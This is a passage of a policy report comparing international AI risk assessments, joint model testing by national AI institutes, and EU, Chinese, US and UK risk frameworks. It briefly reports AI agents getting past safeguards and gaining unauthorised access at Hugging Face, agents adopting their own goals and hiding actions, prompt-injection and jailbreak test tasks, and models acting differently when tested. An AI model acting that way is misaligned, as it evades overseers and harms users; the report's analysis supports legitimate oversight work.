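The report sorts risks into three categories. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks arise from the widespread use of AI and include damage to employment and to people's ability to make their own decisions.

States could adopt this list, but they would have to be careful with its terms. The International AI Safety Report notes in a footnote that the EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently. An AI-assisted biological attack is a systemic risk under the Act, but the report classifies it as malicious use.

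The report also grades evidence, but only in words. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is now robust evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. For others, especially those that depend on future capabilities, the evidence "relies on modelling exercises, laboratory studies under controlled conditions, and theoretical analysis". A government can use these grades to decide which estimates to trust less, but not to work out how much wider their margins of error should be.

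The four scenarios, which range from stagnation to an acceleration in AI progress by 2030, could be more useful. Two states that disagree about the speed of progress could each estimate the risk under all four and compare the results scenario by scenario, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2026 with slow and rapid progress.

The executive summary gives no probability for any catastrophe. One likely reason is what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap, meaning that a model's pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. They add that it is hard to assess how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hinder people trying to make biological weapons. An analyst who wanted a probability would have to put a figure on those obstacles.

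The report omits such estimates even though people who could make them worked on it. Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's work on cyberattacks, was one of its three chapter leads, and the Forecasting Research Institute also contributed.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reports more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

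| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Role of governments | 29 countries nominate reviewers | All UN members can vote on the panel's membership |
| Final say on the text | Writers and chair | Panel members |
| Subject | Risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI |
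| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| United States | Did not back the 2026 edition | Two members, serving in a personal capacity |

The UN panel has wider reach than the safety report and is easier to defend against the charge that one government controls it. Its members promise not to take instructions from any government, and its money came from Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund. Britain started the safety report, and part of the report's secretariat is still based in a British government institute. However, a rival government could point out that one UN panel member is an executive at Google DeepMind.

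The two bodies are not independent. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and advised on the safety report, and the UN panel cites the safety report repeatedly. If both reached the same conclusion, a government should not count their agreement as two independent confirmations.

### "No guarantee" is not a probability

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, only three months after its first meeting in March and days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The report represents a "broad consensus", and members did not have to endorse every point. Its seven subjects include agriculture, jobs, security and child safety.

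Like the safety report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an evidence dilemma in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also finds that developers set their own risk thresholds, without standard tests or outside checks, and that regions have no comparable standards for evaluation.

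Bengio's warning in the press release, which made the headlines, was stronger. He said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) attributed the warning to the panel as a whole.

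The statement is true whether the yearly risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million, because no guarantee is possible in either case. A government could cite it to support almost any policy, and nobody could use it to check whether a model's risk is below a ceiling.

The preliminary report explains some of what an estimate would need. The panel writes that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed for biological and chemical attacks, but that scientists still poorly understand the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic. The panel also excludes military uses of AI, as the General Assembly required, so any figure it produced would leave out state weapons programmes.

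### Two definitions of losing control

The panel can publish shorter briefs between its annual reports. The first, published on 21 September 2026, covers a break-in that summer at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. During a test that OpenAI ran, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got past the safeguards and gained unauthorised access. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

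The immediate lesson in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel's more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

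Although Bengio led both groups, they define loss of control differently. The safety report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The UN brief defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Hugging Face break-in does not meet the first definition, because people stopped the agents, but it arguably met the second while it lasted. If two national teams used past incidents to estimate how often people lose control of AI, one could count zero cases under the first definition and the other could count one under the second.

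The brief took about two months, far less time than reviews of national climate reports take. The next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page.

### Should the reports give numbers?

Drawing on a July 2024 workshop held by Oxford University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports because they did not think one body could do everything. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, and independent scientists would write a narrower one every year on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientific UN panel might dilute the discussion of AI risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

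The General Assembly set up a scientific panel anyway. The preliminary report devotes only a small part of its space to catastrophe, as they feared, but the first brief was entirely about loss of control.

The IPCC shows that governments can agree on probabilities. Representatives of 195 governments approve the summary of each report line by line, including the probabilities it gives. The IPCC expresses these in fixed terms, with "likely" meaning a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. In 2021 it concluded that a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 degrees. It rates its confidence separately, from very low to very high, according to the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

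Approval has drawbacks. A full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, and Pouget and colleagues note that critics accuse the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach a compromise. They think this risk is greatest where uncertainty is greatest, for example in assigning likelihoods to future scenarios.

The IPCC's terms would also be too coarse for a ceiling on AI risk. The table applies them to forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panels.

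| Forecast for 2100 | Probability | Narrowest IPCC term that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or near-permanent collapse, concerned group | 20% | Unlikely (0–33%) |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, rapid AI progress | 10% | Very unlikely (0–10%) |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, slow AI progress | 2% | Extremely unlikely (0–5%) |
| Extinction or near-permanent collapse, sceptics | 0.12% | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) |

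Because the bands overlap, all four also count as "unlikely", so the concerned group and the sceptics could both sign a statement that AI is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, although their forecasts differ by a factor of more than 160. The bottom band is also too wide to separate very small risks. If states agreed a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, a country whose risk was 90 times the ceiling would still be "exceptionally unlikely" to suffer a catastrophe that year.

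Climate scientists can also check their models against past temperatures, but even they do not give probabilities when they understand a process too poorly. The 2021 report warned that the sea could rise by almost 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It said only that this could not be ruled out, and gave no likelihood, because scientists do not know enough about how ice sheets collapse. Unlike the phrase "catastrophic outcomes", though, the warning specified a height, a date and a level of emissions.

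Some members of the UN panel worry that alarming claims already get too much attention in public debate. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quotes Bengio on the difference between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. A probability from the panel could obscure that difference, since newspapers would probably repeat the figure without its margin of error. But if the panel offers no figure, the best-known ones will come from people with no duty to explain their method. That same month, a former Anthropic employee said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

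The evidence dilemma is a reason to publish estimates. If conclusive evidence will come too late, governments have to act on provisional judgements, and a published range with its assumptions is easier to challenge than an official's private guess. The UN panel's mandate allows it to publish such estimates. The panel may not prescribe policy, but it can estimate a probability without recommending what level of risk governments should accept. It must document disagreement as well as consensus, so it could publish the spread of its experts' answers without negotiating a single figure.

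The UN panel would have to choose those experts carefully, because its 40 members include specialists in languages, education and children's rights, and the average of all 40 members' guesses about a pandemic would be of little use. The panel could instead ask a smaller group that includes outside specialists about one precisely defined event under each of the four OECD scenarios.

Governments have so far shown more interest in thresholds than in probabilities. After the September brief, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call for an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, dpa-AFX reported. Such an institution could start without an estimate of risk, but it would need tests whose results governments accept.

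## Joint model tests by national AI institutes

Government institutes from nine countries and the EU have worked on joint tests of AI models since November 2024, when they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. They have run three joint tests and found that competent teams can give the same model quite different scores. In July 2026 they published joint advice on testing. China has still not joined the network.

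### A network without "safety" in its name

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities. Two members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. Britain's institute had become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the Trump administration had renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

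The network's members now present testing largely as a way to build trust in AI and help businesses and governments adopt it. This framing probably makes it easier to keep the United States involved, but it also makes the network less likely to attempt a joint estimate of catastrophic risk.

American officials have also given their membership a political purpose. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Chinese officials would have good reason to think this is aimed at China, so the two countries are unlikely to agree on a method through the network. China could still use the methods the network publishes.

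### One model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes wanted practice in working together more than new findings about the model. Two of the tests were old, and leading models had probably already mastered them. One had primary-school maths problems, and the other had questions about a text, some of which the text did not answer.

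| Institute | Maths problems solved | Reading score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

All three teams gave the model eight worked maths examples and had it reason step by step, yet their first results differed by more than 5 percentage points. They shared their code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they set on the length of its reasoning. Once they fixed these differences, their scores nearly matched.

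The reading scores differed because the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. If a treaty had required safeguards for any model scoring above 80 on such a test, only the American result would have triggered them. The American and British teams each reported a margin of error below half a point, though their scores were more than 9 points apart.

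The teams found it useful to report the range of scores that different instructions produce. Governments can then see how much a result depends on the testers' effort, but a treaty would still have to specify which score in the range counts.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

The American team had also tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests. For the next exercise, staff from several institutes translated and checked the material. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) presented this exercise in Paris that February.

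*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part of a joint test of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Singapore's institute ran 699 English prompts on them, along with full or partial translations into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and were weakest against jailbreaks.

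A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language reviewed the results. In six of the ten languages, the model's judgements differed from the reviewers' in more than 5 per cent of cases. The rate of disagreement was 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of the records of all three exercises.

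Some of these disagreements would be hard to remove. In languages including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. In Japanese and Farsi, among others, the models avoided direct refusals, which would sound impolite. Human reviewers also sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

### Agents that failed in different ways

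Nine members, not including the United States, ran a larger exercise on AI agents in July 2025. Singapore led one section, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which gave two agents tasks involving fraud or sensitive information. The tools were simulated so that nobody could come to harm. One kind of task asked for something criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Another was harmless in itself, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind could easily go wrong, for example when one of the tweets an agent had to post contained a password.

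The agents behaved safely in about 40 per cent of the English tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, across all nine languages, the best result was about 57 per cent for one agent and 35 per cent for the other.

These pass rates are hard to turn into a measure of danger. On the tasks that could easily go wrong, an agent failed if it did something harmful, refused the request, or could not use the tools, so a dangerous agent and an incompetent one could get the same score.

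Automated judging was also less reliable for agents than for chat answers. The two AI judges disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks on average, and in most languages they were more lenient. If people passed an agent on 40 per cent of its tasks, and a judge disagreed with them on 25 per cent of all tasks, always in the agent's favour, the judge's pass rate would be 65 per cent. The real disagreement may be higher, because the human reviewers could see the judges' verdicts.

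### Temperature, attempts and tools

In the British-led part of the agent exercise, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office studied how the testers' settings affect a score. They ran two models on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that the SaferAI researchers used, and on a similar test called Intercode, starting from common settings and then varying them.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
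| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | Accuracy fell as temperature rose for one model, but hardly changed for the other |
| Maximum number of attempts | The two models responded differently |
| Limit on the text an agent may use per attempt, raised from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) | Almost no extra successes |
| Single changes to the tools or instructions | No significant effect |

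A treaty that set one temperature for every model would therefore have disadvantaged one of these models. UK AISI recommends running a few quick trials to find the best settings for each model before the full test.

The results for text limits and tools are weaker evidence, because the teams tested only two models and a few variations. One model gave up early, and the other used the extra text without much success. More capable agents might benefit more, and the network's 2026 guidance cites separate British work in which higher text limits led to more successes on hacking tasks. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate what they can do.

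### Who ran the tests

Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in the three exercises. Singapore and Britain had a recorded role in all three, and the other members each had one in two. The table shows the number of exercises in which an institute did each kind of work. "Designed" means that the institute led part of an exercise or contributed something new, such as tasks, measures or its own variations on a test. Translating and reviewing answers do not count as designing.

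| Institutes | Ran models | Designed | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Singapore (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's staff wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. Money does not fully explain this division of work, since Canada, a richer country, has no recorded model runs either. The records may also be incomplete, as the report on the 2024 exercise names only its three leaders. Adan and colleagues cannot tell whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles.

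This division of work matters for a common method because the institutes discovered the problem with their maths scores only by running the same test three times. In the later exercises, only Singapore's institute ran the models in most languages. If it had made a similar mistake, the others could easily have missed it. A government that only translates prompts or writes tasks also cannot rerun a test when it doubts the result.

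Adan and colleagues recommend letting every participant access the models directly and lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring. They also recommend that testers check automated judges separately in each language. In the agent exercise, the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, has no institute in the network. Adan and colleagues found no fourth joint exercise published by October 2026.

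### What the institutes agreed to write down

After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members published eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report their uncertainty.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper is for evaluators outside the AI companies who use existing tests that software or another AI model can score.

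The members recommend scoring every model's answers in the same way, but they allow different instructions and settings for each model when the aim is to find its best performance. By that standard, the American team's extra work on the reading test was legitimate, as long as the team recorded it. Before two states compare scores, they have to agree whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its performance under fixed conditions.

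Evaluators can also overstate a model's ability by adjusting their instructions until it does well on particular questions. To prevent this, the network suggests experimenting on a few questions, refining the instructions on 70 to 80 per cent of the set, and using the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. This works well for large tests, but Cybench has only about 40 puzzles. The split would leave 8 to 12 for the final score, so solving one more would raise the score by 8 to 13 percentage points.

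The members also want evaluators to keep full logs and record the model's version, its settings, whether its safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran it. The same model can give noticeably different results with different providers. The members advise reading transcripts as well as scores, because models sometimes find the answers online or exploit flaws in a test, and may behave differently if they detect that they are being tested.

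### How it compares with the American draft

Much of this advice comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests that CAISI released for comment in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide's three parts cover choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

| | US draft | Network's guidance |
|---|---|---|
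| Main audience | Technical staff at AI developers, businesses using AI and outside evaluators | Outside evaluators |
| AI agents | Included | Left for later guidance |
| Drawing out a model's best performance | "Performance optimisation" | "Capability elicitation", with advice aimed at outside evaluators |
| Analysing and reporting results | A separate part | No separate part, and interpretation excluded |

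Neither document is binding. Relying on the American draft helps the network's members use the same terms and procedures, but a Chinese official might see the joint guidance as an American standard.

The part on reporting may be missing because of a disagreement the members had already acknowledged. In San Diego they could not agree how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be. A single form would make it easy to see whether two institutes had allowed a model the same number of attempts, but it might not suit every kind of test. A treaty could address this by requiring the same few facts in every report and leaving the rest to the evaluator.

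The members left four other questions open, including what evaluators should disclose and how they should set priorities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the views that individual institutes then published on three of the five questions. Singapore's institute explained how to test a whole AI system rather than the model alone. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to begin with quick tests and to ask which result would change a decision.

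Canada's institute argued that testers should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as successful jailbreaks and test questions about weapons or cyberattacks. Publishing these could help attackers, and developers might train their models on the questions, which would make the scores meaningless. But tests of weapons and cyberattack abilities matter most for catastrophic risk, so other governments would have to accept the most important results without being able to repeat the tests.

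UK AISI's summary doesn't give any institute's view on report templates or on whether evaluations should use risk models. The network uses "risk model" to mean a theory of how a measured ability could lead to harm, and some evaluators already use these models to connect their tests to concrete dangers. Participants in San Diego objected that not every test is meant to measure risk. That is true of tests of general ability, but a test used to enforce a risk ceiling is meant to measure risk.

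### The same score, ten times the risk

Suppose two institutes follow the guidance and both find that a model answers 60 per cent of questions on a biology test correctly. In the earlier pathogen example, one group a year has a 1 in 10 chance of success at each of three steps. Officials in the first state think a model with this score would raise the chance at the production step from 10 to 12 per cent, while officials in the second think the chance would rise to 30 per cent. The first state would report an added risk of 2 in 10,000 a year and the second 2 in 1,000. If both states capped the added risk at 1 in 1,000 a year, only the first would allow the model's release.

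Studies that measure how much better people do a dangerous task with AI than without it could narrow that disagreement. The July guidance leaves them out and refers readers to separate advice from RAND. None of the three joint exercises covered biological or chemical weapons.

The members plan to work next on guidance for testing agents, so for now each government will have to decide how much danger a given score represents.

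## Official AI risk frameworks in the EU, China, the US and the UK

Governments that accept the same test score may still disagree about which dangers to test for. The EU, China, the United States and Britain have each set out the threats they worry about most, in documents that range from guidance on a binding law to a voluntary pledge. These documents overlap heavily on weapons and cyberattacks, but much less on manipulation and social order.

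### Which threats each government puts first

The EU has the most detailed list. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to do so. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft it, including Yoshua Bengio. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every developer following the safety chapter must assess. A model might:

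- help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or contribute to accidents with such materials
- escape people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down
- enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers

American officials concentrate on fewer threats. In June 2025 the Trump administration told CAISI, the American institute, to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers nearly the same risks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies' promise to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The companies also promise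 to monitor alignment, or whether models behave as their developers intend, and to ensure that models do not break into computer systems.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has an even narrower focus. Under it, federal agencies design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, mainly for cybersecurity reasons. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, according to a machine-written summary in the AGORA archive that its editors had not yet reviewed. The scheme itself is confidential. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)).

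One of China's two main texts is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 by TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Catastrophic risk is only part of its scope. It covers AI help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control, but also discrimination, effects on jobs, the manipulation of public opinion and challenges to the existing social order.

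In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is closer to the EU's Code. For threats such as cyberattack, biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, it proposes a yellow line, which gives early warning, and a red line, at which developers should stop. The laboratory tested recent models that month and found that none crossed a red line, though most crossed the yellow line for persuasion.

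When Britain renamed its AI institute in February 2025, ministers said it would focus on security threats, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute's researchers also study AI systems that act on their own, AI's influence on people's beliefs, and how well society could withstand misuse. Britain has no equivalent of the Code, which tells developers how to assess these risks.

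| Threat | EU | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Compulsory for developers that sign the Code | In both frameworks | Named in the accord and in CAISI's instructions | Priority |
| Cyberattack | Compulsory | In both | Named in the accord; main subject of the June order | Priority |
| Loss of human control | Compulsory | In both | Partly covered, through alignment and unintended hacking | Research subject |
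| Manipulation | Compulsory when it affects large populations or powerful decision-makers | In both | Not named in the accord | Research subject |
| Social stability | Developers must consider risks to society as a whole | Named by the government framework | Not named in the accord | Research on society's resilience |

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes, argues that the major powers already agree on the first four threats. The piece promotes a think tank's proposal for a global compact, and stressing agreement helps that cause. Its case is strong for weapons and cyberattacks but weaker for manipulation, which the White House accord left out three months later. It is only half right about loss of control, since the accord does not mention a model that resists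 being shut down.

Manipulation would be particularly hard to test jointly because each government fears different content. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it checked how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's version of events. Chinese regulators require AI services to respect the party's values. A model that accurately describes the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 might pass an American test of political influence and fail a Chinese one. Weapons and cyberattacks are therefore the obvious subjects for a common method to cover first, with loss of control a possible third.

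GCSP also reports growing agreement on which models deserve scrutiny. South Korea's rules, China's TC260 framework and a draft American law all use a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that, 10²⁵ operations. Governments could agree on a common threshold fairly easily, but it would only tell them which models to assess.

### What the White House accord adds

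The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duty. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company will run its own controls, have them checked by an internal team and then by an independent auditor or evaluator, and report to a committee of independent directors.

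The outside auditor checks whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what that means. If a developer chose to screen only English-language requests for help with pathogens, an auditor could truthfully report that the screening worked even if requests in other languages got through.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and those meetings may produce an American method. The accord also allows that Congress might later turn its steps into law. It sets no risk limit that an auditor could check a model against.

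On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by late November 2026. If the definition includes a threshold for computing power or performance, it could help settle which models American rules cover, though the new name alone does not change how anyone measures risk.

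### The EU Code, step by step

The Code's chapter on safety and security is the closest thing any government has to a full written procedure for assessing catastrophic risk from AI. A developer that follows it first writes a framework, a document that describes how it will assess and reduce the risks of all its models. The developer must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, within five working days of approving the framework.

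**Identifying risks.** The developer must assess the four compulsory risks and look for others under the broad headings of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which run from public health to society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give examples including major accidents, concentration of power, and harm to the welfare of animals and other non-humans. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, called threat models in earlier sections. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of them in "appropriate" detail.

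The developer gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews. It then tests the model, including with open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. It works out how each scenario could lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. After release, it must keep monitoring the model and give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

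For each risk, the developer defines tiers of danger in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though a developer may add risk estimates. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. In a hypothetical example, a developer might put a model that explains published biology in the first tier and one that helps a novice grow a known pathogen in the second. The developer must also include in its framework an estimate of when it expects to reach the next tier, given as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

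**Deciding whether to proceed.** The developer compares the model with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin that must allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model and users getting round safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add protections, and start the assessment again.

**Reporting.** By the time it releases the model, the developer must send the AI Office a model report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report includes the risk estimates, the relevant test results and how the testers drew out the model's abilities. The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report at least every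 six months.

This is far more than the summaries California's law requires. An official with a good model report would have most of the information a foreign government would need to repeat the assessment. The public sees a shortened version, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The Code also requires a developer to send a first report within two days if its model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. GCSP suggests a single international deadline of about 72 hours. Common incident records would let analysts compare their estimates with actual incidents, at least for the more frequent kinds of harm.

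### What the Code leaves to each company

The Code leaves the most important quantities to companies, which choose their own scenarios, risk tiers, safety margins and acceptable level of risk. They also choose how to state an estimate. Samwald and colleagues accept a single word such as "moderate", a pair of words for probability and severity such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages combined with a range of losses in euros.

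Suppose two companies both estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model enables an attack causing €2 billion of damage. The first calls anything below 1 in 100 "unlikely", and the second uses that word only below 1 in 10,000. Both will report a high impact, but the first will call the event unlikely and the second will call it possible. The AI Office could then conclude that the second company's risk is greater, even though the estimates are the same.

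Percentages would be clearer, but the Code's example of a numerical estimate does not specify a time period. A risk of 5 per cent a year becomes about 14 per cent over three years of use, so readers would need to know which period a company's estimate covered. The Code also requires developers to say how a model changes the overall level of risk, but it does not set the baseline for measuring that change.

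Its glossary defines "state of the art" methods, which developers must use, as the forefront of research, governance and technology. The definition names no method, so it does little to fill the gap that Jackson and colleagues described after their workshop on risk modelling.

The moving baseline is also a problem under a further rule, which sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on simple tests, raise no materially different scenarios and have no known features that increase the risk. Developers may ignore minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk. But once a new model has passed a full assessment, it can become the reference for the next one. Ten small gains could then add up to a large one, though a regulator that compared the tenth model with the first would notice.

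Setting the tiers in advance makes it harder for a company to loosen its risk tolerance just before a release. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, argues that it prevents this, but a company may still revise its framework, provided it records how and why and the AI Office receives the new version. That record matters because some past revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025).

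Their study, from SaferAI, the non-profit behind the cyberattack estimates, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

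The scores depend on SaferAI's view of good practice, since its researchers also proposed the model that the criteria follow. The study judged what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. The lowest of these best-practice scores was 39 per cent, for analysing and evaluating risk, which is the part a common method needs most.

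### Who has signed, and what happens to those who do not

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models, so fewer companies use it than the number of signatures suggests.

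A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act and show this in some other way, without the lighter paperwork that the Commission promises signatories. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still tell a signatory that its chosen level of risk is too high.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models marketed before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's page on the Code mentions no enforcement action.

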